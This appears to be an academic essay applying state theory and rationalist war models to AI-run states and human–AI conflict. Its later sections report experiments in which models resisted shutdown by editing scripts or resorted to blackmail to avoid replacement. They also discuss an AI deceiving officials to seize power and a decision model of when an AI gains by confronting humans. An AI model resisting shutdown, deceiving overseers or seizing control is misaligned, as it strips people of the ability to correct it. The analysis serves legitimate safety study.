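In *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, Sean Fleming explains how a state can wage war or borrow money without having a mind. He starts from an inconsistency in Hobbes's *Leviathan*. One chapter defines a person as someone who represents another, and a later chapter defines a person as someone whom another represents. When a lawyer represents a client, the lawyer is the person under the first definition and the client is the person under the second. Fleming argues that Hobbes's state is a person only in the second sense. In theatrical terms, the state is a character, like Robin Hood, and the sovereign is the actor who plays it.

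Hobbes thought that even a bridge could be a person in this sense. A bridge can't speak or decide anything, but an authorized overseer can make contracts in its name that give it rights and obligations. In Fleming's reading, Hobbes's state has no more agency than the bridge. Many readers, including Pettit, have taken that state to be an early version of a group agent, which Fleming thinks is a mistake.

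He describes political representation as a triangle. Subjects authorise representatives, the representatives act on the state's behalf, and the state passes the resulting benefits and burdens on to its subjects. Treaties last because they bind the state, which many people leave out when they say that representatives act for the people. A treaty that bound only the government that signed it would lapse at the next change of government, and one that bound only the citizens of the day would lapse as they died.

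The theory also helps explain the law. Fleming (2017), in *Moral agents and legal persons*, contrasts two views of why states are responsible. Philosophers commonly hold that states are responsible because they are moral agents, while international lawyers commonly hold that they are responsible as principals who act through others. On the lawyers' view, it makes sense that states owe compensation but don't face criminal punishment, just as an employer who is not guilty of anything may have to pay for damage an employee did at work.

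Fleming doesn't think this is fair to the people who pay. Young Greeks inherited debts from governments that earlier generations had elected, and Iraqis had to pay for a war waged by a dictator who terrorised them. He thinks holding states responsible is tragic but, under certain conditions, politically legitimate.

Defenders of group agency can reply that Fleming's theory answers a different question from Wendt's. A bank can use a rule for attributing debts to work out whether France still owes it money. But the rule doesn't help a general who wants to know whether France will send troops, because that depends on how the French government forms its beliefs and reaches its decisions. The two theories are compatible, since a state could own the acts of its officials and also be an agent. Fleming's theory does, however, remove one common reason for believing in group agents, which is that somebody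 has to owe reparations.

Authorisation also needs careful definition. In 1914 Mexican officers demanded money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a French citizen, and killed him when he could not pay. Nobody had authorised this, but in 1929 an international commission held Mexico responsible, because the men had acted as officers and used the means their position gave them. The law therefore attributes some acts to a state even when its representatives have broken its rules. Fleming abandons Hobbes's idea of authority, which was unanimous, unlimited and irrevocable, so he could define authorisation to cover such cases.

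### Agents that are not people

Toni Erskine agrees with Wendt that states are more than metaphorically agents, but she rejects his worry that a state without a collective consciousness is an impoverished person. In *Moral Agents, ‘Living Machines’, but Not People*, presented in June 2026, she argues that Wendt's slogan foreshadowed a regressive tendency to defend states' agency by showing how much they resemble human beings. Lerner's work on conscious states looks like an example of this tendency. Erskine thinks an agent can be completely unlike a human being and still have duties.

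A moral agent, in her account, can understand moral requirements, reflect on its reasons and act on its conclusions. In 2024 she argued that, to qualify, an organisation must have a lasting identity that is more than the identities of its members, a way of deciding that can commit it to a policy its members reject, a means of carrying out its decisions, and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states meet these conditions, but the G7 has no formal structure for deciding as a body, so any blame directed at it should go to its member states.

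Erskine distinguishes three types of moral agent:

| | Flesh-and-blood | Institutional | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Most adult human beings | Most states | None yet, in her view in 2024 |
| Made of | A living body | People, rules and procedures | Hardware and software |
| Do we owe it anything for its own sake? | Yes | No, but we do owe something to its members | No |

She borrows the sociologist Max Weber's phrase "living machine" for institutions, because they consist partly of people and partly of the rules that coordinate them. Punishing a state with sanctions can therefore hurt its citizens. A synthetic agent would have no members to hurt, but shutting it down could still harm people who relied on it, such as an elderly man whose robot looked after him.

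To be a moral agent, an AI system would need what Erskine calls reflexive autonomy. It would have to evaluate and revise the code its makers gave it, and act for reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a naval defence system that can find, track and fire at targets by itself, falls far short of this. The condition is harder to apply to more recent systems, because they can criticise their instructions and sometimes refuse them, but can't normally change their own weights. Humans can't rewire their brains at will either, so revising one's plans and principles in response to reasons might be enough. Erskine's claim that we would owe a synthetic agent nothing for its own sake is also less secure than it looks in the table, because it assumes that such an agent would feel nothing.

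Erskine's more immediate fear is "misplaced responsibility", in which people treat an AI tool as though it could take over a duty or some of the blame. For example, the Super aEgis II, a robotic gun turret designed for the border between North and South Korea, can select targets by itself, but a human operator must enter a password and approve each shot. If she approves whatever the turret selects, the decisions are still hers, although she may feel that she is only following instructions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence. Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems, warns that such systems can act as a "moral buffer" between people and their actions.

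Erskine sees no reason why governments should be immune to automation bias. A cabinet might rely on an AI system to estimate an enemy's intentions and the likely casualties of a war, and then feel less responsible for starting it. The cabinet would still be fully responsible, because the system can't bear any responsibility. Erskine is predicting that automation bias will extend from individual operators to cabinets, though, and some ministers may have political reasons to challenge the system. People do readily see human qualities in machines. In one test, a mine-clearing robot built like a stick insect kept crawling as it lost its legs one after another, until the colonel in charge stopped the test because he thought it inhumane.

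Erskine thinks that if AI systems did become moral agents, people could make a different mistake by expecting them to share human morals. A synthetic agent might feel no hatred for an enemy, but it would feel no pity either. It would have no pain to fear, so it might not hold back in the hope that an enemy would do the same. This last point is less convincing for an AI-run state, because a system whose task was to protect a population would have a reason to spare enemy cities if doing so made attacks on its own cities less likely.

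### Whose acts would count as an AI-run state's?

Fleming's theory is easy to apply when a president signs whatever an AI system recommends. The president is the authorised representative, so the signature binds the state even if the president never read the document.

Suppose instead that a parliament passes a law allowing an AI system to conclude trade agreements by itself. We could regard the system as the state's representative, because it can negotiate and accept terms, unlike Hobbes's bridge, which can't speak and so needs an overseer. Or we could regard it as a tool that the parliament uses, as a shop uses a vending machine to sell drinks. The agreement binds the state either way, so other governments need not settle which description is right. The difference matters more inside the state. If legislators call the system a representative, they may be tempted to blame it for bad agreements,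 even though they chose it and can replace it. This is the misplaced responsibility that Erskine fears.

The case is harder if a system disobeys. Suppose an AI system in charge of air defence bombs a foreign port, although its instructions forbid attacks abroad. If only acts within the instructions counted as the state's, the state could disown the attack as a malfunction. The ruling on the Mexican officers supports attributing the attack to the state, because the system used weapons that the state had given it for official purposes. That is the better rule for AI-run states, since others could hardly rely on a promise from a government that could disown any act of its machines. If foreign hackers had taken control of the system, the attack would not be the state's act, although the state might still be at fault for failing to secure the system.

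An AI system might also take power without authorisation, for example by deceiving officials until they could no longer overrule it. In Fleming's terms, it would resemble someone who forges a client's signature. But in international practice, a usurper's acts can still bind the state. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and lost it two years later. In 1923 the arbitrator William Howard Taft held that Tinoco's government could bind the country because it had actually been in control, even though several powers had never recognised it. By that standard, treaties made by a usurping AI system could bind citizens who had never accepted its rule.

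A gradual change would be harder to judge than a coup. Elections might continue while ministers came to depend on systems they could neither understand nor do without. The state would still tax its citizens and honour its treaties, so two sides of Fleming's triangle would remain, but the authorisation that runs from subjects to representatives would weaken and might end on no particular day. Since Fleming rejects Hobbes's idea that authorisation is irrevocable, one practical test is whether the citizens or their representatives could still dismiss the systems.

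## Survival as the basic goal of states and of AI systems

Theorists who treat states as rational actors have to decide what states want before they can predict what states will do. Most political realists start by assuming that states want to survive.

### Waltz's assumption

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the founding text of neorealism. John Mearsheimer, another leading realist, writes in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz's theory assumes that states are the key actors in an anarchic system and that their primary motive is to survive, which means guarding their sovereignty. Waltz allowed states' other aims to vary without limit, from ruling the world to being left alone, but a state must survive to achieve any of them.

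Waltz assumed, as a simplification, that states seek to survive. He justified the assumption by the predictions it led to, chiefly that states balance against powerful rivals. He granted that some states value other things more than survival, and might prefer merging with a neighbour to remaining separate. He also did not think that a concern for survival lies behind everything a state does.

Waltz also borrowed an argument from economics for why the simplification should work. Economists assume that firms maximise profits. Few managers calculate so exactly, but the assumption still predicts markets fairly well because firms that lose money for long enough go bankrupt and other firms copy the successful ones. Waltz thought competition under anarchy had a similar effect. States that neglect their security suffer for it, and their neighbours notice. Eventually, the remaining states behave as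 if they sought survival, whatever their leaders intend.

This argument holds only if a fair number of states die, or at least come close, and if careless states die more often than careful ones. Governments can't learn much from disasters that strike both alike.

### From survival to power

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer made five assumptions:

1. The international system is anarchic.
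2. Great powers have some ability to attack one another.
3. No state can be certain of another state's intentions.
4. Survival is the primary goal of great powers.
5. Great powers are rational actors. (Mearsheimer later defended this one at book length with Sebastian Rosato.)

Mearsheimer argued that these assumptions together lead states to compete for power, though none of them alone makes a state aggressive. Suppose a great power has a well-armed neighbour. The neighbour could attack, and it might want to, now or under its next government. Nobody would be obliged to help. A state that wants above all to survive will therefore want to be stronger than its neighbour. It can't tell how much strength it will need in twenty years, so it takes more whenever it can do so without too much loss or risk, and it feels safe only when it dominates its region. The neighbour reasons the same way, and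 the two become rivals even if both want only to be safe.

The conclusion follows only if gaining power usually makes a state safer, and Waltz doubted this. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1989) treats power as a possibly useful means and argues that states run risks if they have too little or too much of it. Weakness can tempt an attacker, but great strength can lead other states to arm and form alliances. Germany's naval build-up before 1914, for instance, helped drive Britain towards France and Russia. Waltz and Mearsheimer both start from the goal of survival but disagree about how much power a state should seek. Both differ from Hans Morgenthau, who, on Waltz's reading, saw power as an end in itself.

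### How states have died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) reports that from 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, at a time when there were only about a third as many states as there are now. Roughly a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point. Waltz's argument depends on some states failing to survive, and these figures show that many did, at least before 1945.

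It is less clear that the careless states were the ones that died. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that power was only tenuously related to survival and that location mattered more. The states in greatest danger were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, leaving no independent Polish state for over a century. A buffer state can follow all of a neorealist's advice and still die because of its location.

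Fazal's evidence also suggests that recognition helps states survive. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had only commercial agreements with imperial powers were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East where those powers kept consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Sindh but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later took them over. However, the missions may not have protected anyone, because an imperial government might have seen little point in sending an ambassador to a country it hoped to annex.

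After 1945 violent state death almost stopped. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and the United Nations Charter contains, though she also mentions nuclear weapons and the growth of trade. The change is awkward for Waltz, because states could now survive without making much effort to. She gives the example of Zaire, whose dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, could focus on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend the borders. A firm run that way would probably have gone bankrupt. A neorealist can answer that Waltz was mainly interested in great powers, and that a state would be unwise to rely on the norm after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But if most states would have survived anyway, their survival is poor evidence that they were trying to survive.

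These counts depend on what scholars accept as a state. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, by Ryan Griffiths and Charles Butcher, lists 363 states, including a hundred that earlier lists left out. It lists 134 states for 1816, and the number then fell until 1912 through conquest, accession and unification. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, also includes "territorial contenders", which control a populated territory but lack diplomatic recognition. He finds that stronger states are no less likely to die, and that states that win conflicts do not last longer.

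Lemke disagrees with Fazal about the norm. His chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) shows that state death became less likely after 1945, but only for territorial contenders, even though the norm is supposed to protect sovereign states. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. Lemke's notion of state death includes cases where a territorial contender replaces a government, which many people would call civil wars that the government lost. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo calls his notion unconventional because it includes these cases.

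Fazal and Lemke do agree that strength is a poor guide to which states survive. This weakens Waltz's argument about selection but doesn't quite refute it. States that feel threatened tend to arm more than states that feel safe, just as sick people take more medicine than healthy ones. Arms could therefore protect the states that have them even if those states survive no longer than others. To detect that protection, a researcher would have to measure how much danger each state was in to begin with.

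### States that chose to end

Some states have ended without anyone forcing them to. On 23 August 1990 the East German parliament voted by 294 to 62 to join West Germany, and on 3 October East Germany ceased to exist. Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, dismembered in 1939, restored after the Second World War and dissolved in 1992, according to the Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*. Germany brought about the 1939 breakup, but Czechoslovakia's own parliament voted for the 1992 dissolution, although polls suggested that most citizens wanted to keep the common state.

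In a 2003 article, Dustin Howes used cases of states "choosing to die" to question what theorists assume states want. Waltz had allowed for such cases, and a defender of the assumption can add that they are rare. East Germany may also have been choosing between a quick end and a slow one, since by 1990 its economy was failing and its people were leaving. But Czechoslovakia faced no such threat, and a theory that treats survival as the primary goal doesn't explain why a secure state would dissolve itself.

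These cases are easier to understand if we ask who made the decision and what they stood to lose. *Making sense of survival* argues that neorealists conflate several meanings of "survival", and proposes looking instead at how much the governing elite cares about the stability of its regime and the integrity of its territory. In 1990, parties favouring unification won East Germany's first free election, so most members of the new parliament had no regime to protect. Václav Klaus and Vladimír Mečiar, the Czech and Slovak leaders who negotiated the split, each went on to govern an independent country.

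On this account, people want their state to survive when its survival serves their other purposes. Survival is then not the basic goal that Waltz took it to be, and a theorist has to know something about domestic politics to predict what a state will fight for.

### Instrumental convergence

The usual argument that AI systems would seek to survive treats survival as a means to other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of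 death, the robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. The model has a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for being in each situation. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation, and an optimal policy yields the most reward in the long run. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most of the goals an agent could have, rather than for one particular goal.

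Suppose an agent can either enter "off", where it will remain, or go to a junction and choose between three other lasting outcomes, A, B and C. It cares only about where it ends up. If all rankings of the four outcomes without ties are equally likely, "off" is best one time in four. The rest of the time, the agent should go to the junction, even though nobody has given it a desire to stay on. With 99 outcomes beyond the junction, "off" would be best one time in a hundred.

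The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping "off" with A, B or C in any ranking that puts "off" first produces a ranking that sends the agent to the junction. Every ranking that favours shutting down therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the general result that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, in the sense of keeping a range of options open. For an agent that maximises its average reward, this usually means heading for the larger set of possible final outcomes.

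### Objections to instrumental convergence

In a 2019 debate with Russell, the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that people wrongly attribute to machines a drive for self-preservation that evolution gave to animals. He was right that machines need not have this instinct, but the coffee robot would resist being switched off even without it. LeCun's other objection, that engineers could add safeguards to a machine's goals, is better, because the robot would have no reason to resist if its goals included letting people switch it off.

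In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow takes up the same question as Turner and colleagues but reaches a weaker conclusion. He considers an agent with randomly chosen desires and works out which choices rationality favours. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's present desires, and that give it more options later, but none towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fears about superintelligence only weakly at best.

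In the junction example, the agent's reason for staying on comes entirely from the choice it would have at the junction. Suppose a fair lottery sent it to A, B or C instead. If its utilities for "off", A, B and C are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, then "off" beats the lottery exactly half the time. An AI system with no say in what happened after it stayed on would not have this reason to do so.

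The result also depends on which outcomes we count. If the agent could choose between being paused, archived and deleted, and there was only one way to stay on, then by the same arithmetic it would favour some form of "off" three times in four. Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply to both points that a capable system that keeps running has more choices, and can bring about more outcomes, than one that is off. That seems right for a system with broad access to the world, but it is less obvious for one that answers questions about tax forms.

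Another objection is that developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems to be helpful and to follow instructions, and a system that mainly wanted to follow its operator's instructions would normally shut down when asked. But training is imprecise, and when nobody can tell exactly which goals a system has acquired, a result about most goals is at least a reason for caution. Turner's thesis extends the theory from optimal policies to policies that real systems learn. Even so, we can't infer from a result about most possible goals how likely a particular training method is to produce one of them.

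### Experiments on shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested this directly in 2025. It gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. The model could find and alter the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When asked to allow itself to be shut down, it still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100. Palisade later tested over a dozen models. Some rarely or never interfered, while one did so in as many as 97 per cent of runs under some versions of the instructions.

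Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation. They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced in Palisade's set-up, and concluded that the model was trying to finish the maths problems because it took them to be its main task. When they told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini and two OpenAI models stopped resisting. But Palisade found that models resisted more often when also told that they would never run again, which ambiguity about the task doesn't easily explain. A model might also have learned this response from stories in which machines fight for their lives.

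The DeepMind explanation is close to instrumental convergence, since resisting shutdown to finish a task is what the coffee robot does. Unlike the robot, these models stopped resisting when given a clear instruction, so finishing the task did not outweigh obedience once they understood what people wanted.

In an Anthropic study from June 2025, each model managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and critics thought the scenario steered them towards blackmail. In a version where Claude could state whether it believed the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in about 7 per cent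 of those in which it said it was being tested. Claude may have behaved better when it thought someone was watching, or the runs may have differed in other ways that affected both its belief and its behaviour.

In early 2026 Palisade moved its test to a robot dog on patrol. The model controlling the dog sometimes altered the software after seeing a person press the shutdown button, so that the patrol could continue. The robot makes the behaviour easier to picture but does not resolve the dispute about its cause. None of these experiments establishes that a model has a lasting preference for its own survival across tasks, which an AI actor would need to resemble the states in Waltz's theory.

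### When an AI would prefer confrontation

An AI that would rather stay on might still decide that resisting is not worth the trouble. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this decision. The AI receives a reward of 1 for each period in which it runs. It discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward in the next period is worth γ times as much as the same reward today. If it cooperates, there is a probability *p* in each period that people will shut it down for good. Its expected total is then

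V(cooperate) = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it seizes control instead, it pays a one-off cost *C* and gets no reward in that period, but can never be shut down afterwards:

V(confront) = −C + γ / (1 − γ)

Confrontation is the better choice if *C* is below the difference between γ/(1 − γ) and the value of cooperating. For γ = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent, this is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to be rid of the risk. Less patient systems would pay much less, as some of Saklakov's cases illustrate:

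| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per period | Cost of confrontation | Net gain from confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 | +47.8 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50 | −1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3 | +0.7 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5 | −1.3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | −0.3 |

In the last case, the AI would not take over even if it lost only one period's reward by doing so, because it gives too little weight to the future.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and the results change considerably without this assumption. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, the AI in the table's first case would need about a 52 per cent chance of success before confrontation was worthwhile. A patient AI with a one-in-three chance of winning would put up with the off-switch.

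With γ still at 0.99, reducing the shutdown risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the highest cost the AI would accept from 48.75 to about 8. At 0.01 per cent, the AI would not confront anyone even at no cost. People could therefore make conflict less likely by using the off-switch less, but they would then have less protection against an AI that turned out to be dangerous. The model does not include any bargain between the two sides over the switch.

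Saklakov also claims, citing Turner and colleagues, that almost any reward function without a penalty for harming people would lead an AI to confront them. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it covers only most reward functions and doesn't account for losses from a fight. In the junction example, "off" was the best outcome for a quarter of the rankings, which is too large a share to neglect. The model also gives the AI a reason to survive by ending all reward at shutdown. An AI that wanted a disease cured could value the cure just as much if other researchers found it after the AI had been switched off.

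Saklakov then adds people who can choose to trust the AI or to shut it down first. If both sides know that the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, no peaceful equilibrium exists. If the AI would lose something, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because people who suspect the AI may still strike first. Under Mearsheimer's third assumption, two states can likewise become enemies without either wanting a fight. Saklakov also argues that checking an advanced system's incentives could be computationally intractable, but the results he relies on concern the hardest cases, and a particular system might be easier to check.

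### What has to survive

Waltz's argument from selection and the argument from instrumental convergence need different evidence. Selection acts on states over generations, whether or not their leaders think about survival, so scholars can test Waltz's argument by examining which states died. Under instrumental convergence, an AI system could infer that it must keep running to achieve its goals, even if it is new and no other system has been shut down. Testing this argument requires knowing the system's goals and what it could do if it kept running.

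Selection may also affect AI systems, but developers currently do most of the selecting. A company is likely to withdraw or retrain a model that openly resists shutdown. This favours models that comply, but it could also favour models that resist only in ways their developers fail to notice. If AI systems could run and copy themselves without anyone's permission, the ones hardest to remove would become more common, which would be closer to the competition Waltz describes.

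It is also less clear what survival means for an AI system than for a state. A developer might delete one running copy while thousands of others continue, stop every copy but keep the weights in storage, or retrain the model so that it keeps running with different goals. For an agent in Omohundro's or Bostrom's sense, retraining could be the worst of these. A system whose goal is to protect a forest has little reason to keep running if it will be retrained to help a logging company. It might accept deletion, however, if a better system with the same goal was ready to replace it.

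It can also be unclear whether a state has survived. After the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government, Hungary kept its borders but lost control of its policies. Fazal counts the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although both countries stayed on the map. She also finds that about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back. Poland returned after 123 years because enough people still wanted a Polish state. An AI model, by contrast, could be restored from stored weights after a century even if nobody had remembered it, as long as someone still had a computer that could run it.

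In an AI-run state, it would matter which of these things the system was meant to preserve. Suppose a richer neighbour proposes a union like Germany's in 1990, and most citizens are in favour. A system meant to serve the citizens could recommend accepting. One meant to preserve the state would have a reason to refuse, and perhaps to keep the citizens from voting on the proposal. A system whose goal was to stay in charge might support or oppose the union, depending on whose AI would govern the new country.

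## How private information leads rational actors to war

Two actors that both want to survive have a strong reason not to fight each other. War kills people and destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. If both can foresee this, they should be able to find a division that each prefers to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, says the central puzzle about war is that wars keep happening despite these losses.

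The usual explanations for war don't show why rational states fail to settle. Anarchy explains why nobody stops a state from attacking, but not why the state would choose an attack over a less destructive settlement. Each side may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but a deal might give both of them even more.

### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. Either can insist on a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. On average, the fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30.

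The general case works the same way. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability *p*. War would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, in the same units as the prize. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A, which prefers any larger share *x*. B gets 1 − *x* from a deal and 1 − *p* − *b* from war, so it prefers the deal if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both sides prefer peace when

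p − a < x < p + b

This is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, regardless of how strong either side is. A weak state should therefore expect peace, though on bad terms. The costs are measured relative to the stakes, so even a small war has a large *a* and *b* if neither state cares much about the prize.

The derivation makes four assumptions:

1. Each side is a single actor that bears the costs of its own war.
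2. There is one true value of *p*, and both sides know this even if their estimates differ.
3. Both sides are indifferent to risk, so that an even chance of the whole prize is worth exactly half of it.
4. The prize can be divided in any proportion.

The first assumption excludes leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the burden. Fearon thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice, but he sets them aside to find out whether war could happen without them.

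Risk aversion tends to widen the bargaining range, while a taste for risk can eliminate it. Suppose *p* is 0.5, both costs are 0.1, and A values a share *x* at only *x*². War is still worth 0.4 to A, but A now prefers a deal only if it gets more than 0.63 of the prize, and B will concede no more than 0.6. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, with Hitler a possible exception. But a state could have them even if its leaders don't. If any one minister can approve a gamble, the government may seek risk even though every minister is risk-neutral.

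When states dispute something that seems indivisible, they can usually add money or concessions on other issues to the bargain. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have used them to allocate construction contracts. Yet in 1870 a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and no one proposed that the candidates take turns. Fearon concludes that when states can't divide something, the reason is more often domestic politics than the nature of the thing.

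### Disagreement about strength

If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each will insist on at least $80, and no split can satisfy them both. More generally, suppose A puts its own chance of winning at *p* and B puts A's chance at *q*. A will insist on at least *p* − *a*, and B will concede no more than *q* + *b*, so optimism rules out a deal, and can cause a war, only when *p* − *q* is greater than the combined costs, *a* + *b*.

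In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Russia therefore saw little reason to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew how far a decade of reforms had improved its own army. But it could not easily correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

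Japan had what Fearon calls private information, which is knowledge one side has about its own strength or resolve that the other side lacks. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he argues that two rational actors with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. But a rational actor should treat its rival's confidence as evidence. When Japan refused to back down, Russian leaders should have suspected that the Japanese army was better than they had thought.

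Fearon admits that he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because a rival stood firm in a crisis. Leaders do often revise their views of a rival's willingness to fight. This suggests that poor reasoning may explain disagreements about strength better than secrecy does, and that private information matters more when it is about resolve.

### A demand that risks war

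Two states can fight even if they agree exactly about their strength. Suppose both know that *p* is 0.5 and that war would cost A 0.1. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.25. B knows which, but A knows only that the higher cost has a probability of 0.6. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

If its cost is 0.05, B will concede up to 0.55 of the prize. If its cost is 0.25, it will concede up to 0.75. A can therefore demand 0.55 and be sure of getting it. If A demands 0.75, it gets this six times in ten and a war worth 0.4 the other four times:

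0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.61

The larger demand is better on average, so a rational A makes it, and war follows four times in ten. In each of those wars, both sides would have preferred an even split to fighting. A would make the safe demand instead if the probability of the higher cost were below 3/7 (about 43 per cent), or if war cost A itself more than 0.25.

The rule that A makes only one demand is less artificial than it looks. If B knew that A would ask for less after a refusal, B would have a reason to refuse even when its cost of war was high, so A would learn little from the refusal.

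### Why talk fails and costly signals can work

A can't learn what a war would cost B by asking. B does better if A demands 0.55 instead of 0.75, so a B with a high cost will claim that its cost is low. Fearon proves that if announcements don't themselves affect either state's payoff, and A doesn't choose randomly between demands, A will make the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war will not change.

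In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to bluff. The German secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also concealed how strongly he had backed Austria, partly so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. This may be one reason why Britain did not give a stronger warning until 29 July.

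A signal is more informative if a state with less resolve would not want to copy it. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad, and making a threat that would be embarrassing at home to abandon. But some costly signals don't reveal resolve. Suppose that A, once it is sure of B's cost of fighting, settles for the middle of the bargaining range. B then gets 0.525 if its cost is low and 0.425 if it is high. A high-cost B would burn up to 0.1 to be mistaken for a low-cost one, while a low-cost B would burn only up to 0.075 to be recognised, because it could get 0.45 by fighting instead. B therefore cannot prove that its cost is low by burning money.

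A risk of war can separate a B with a high cost of war from one with a low cost. Suppose B can mobilise its army, which starts a war by accident with probability *r*. A high-cost B that bluffs would get 0.525 without a war and only 0.25 with one, so if *r* is above about 36 per cent, it would rather admit its high cost. A low-cost B loses much less from war and will mobilise anyway. If *r* is 40 per cent, A can believe the signal, but two in five of the states that send it go to war. This is why Fearon thinks costly signals may not reduce the overall risk of war and can even increase it.

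A state can also use war itself as a signal. Finland may have fought the Soviet Union in 1939 partly to show that it would be hard to subdue, even though it was likely to lose.

Fearon concedes that states always have secrets and reasons to lie, so these can't by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. The explanation has to come from things that vary, such as how uncertain each side is about what the other stands to lose by fighting, and how much each would lose by guessing wrong.

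### Would humans and AI misjudge each other?

Goldstein uses a similar model for a war between humanity and AI, except that war destroys a share *d* of the prize. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B, and A's share in a deal must lie between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

Goldstein gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is the smallest share B will accept, so the most B will leave for A is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the correct range is from 0.4 to 0.6.

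If A puts its chance of winning at *p*, B puts A's chance at *q*, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize, then no deal is acceptable to both sides when *p* − *q* is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*). For *d* = 0.2, the gap must exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize or more, an acceptable deal exists however much the two sides disagree about A's chance of winning. This is reassuring about the most destructive wars, but only if both sides would suffer from the destruction. An AI actor that cared only about its data centres, for example, might not mind the loss of a continent's farmland.

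Goldstein gives seven reasons why an AI's strength is unusually hard to judge:

1. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, don't translate into a chance of victory.
2. The two sides might fight mainly over information and control of the internet, which has few precedents.
3. Weapons that work on people may not work on machines; poison gas doesn't harm a computer chip.
4. There have been no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from.
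5. People can't read an AI system's plans from its internal workings.
6. AI systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings.
7. They may make decisions far faster than people can.

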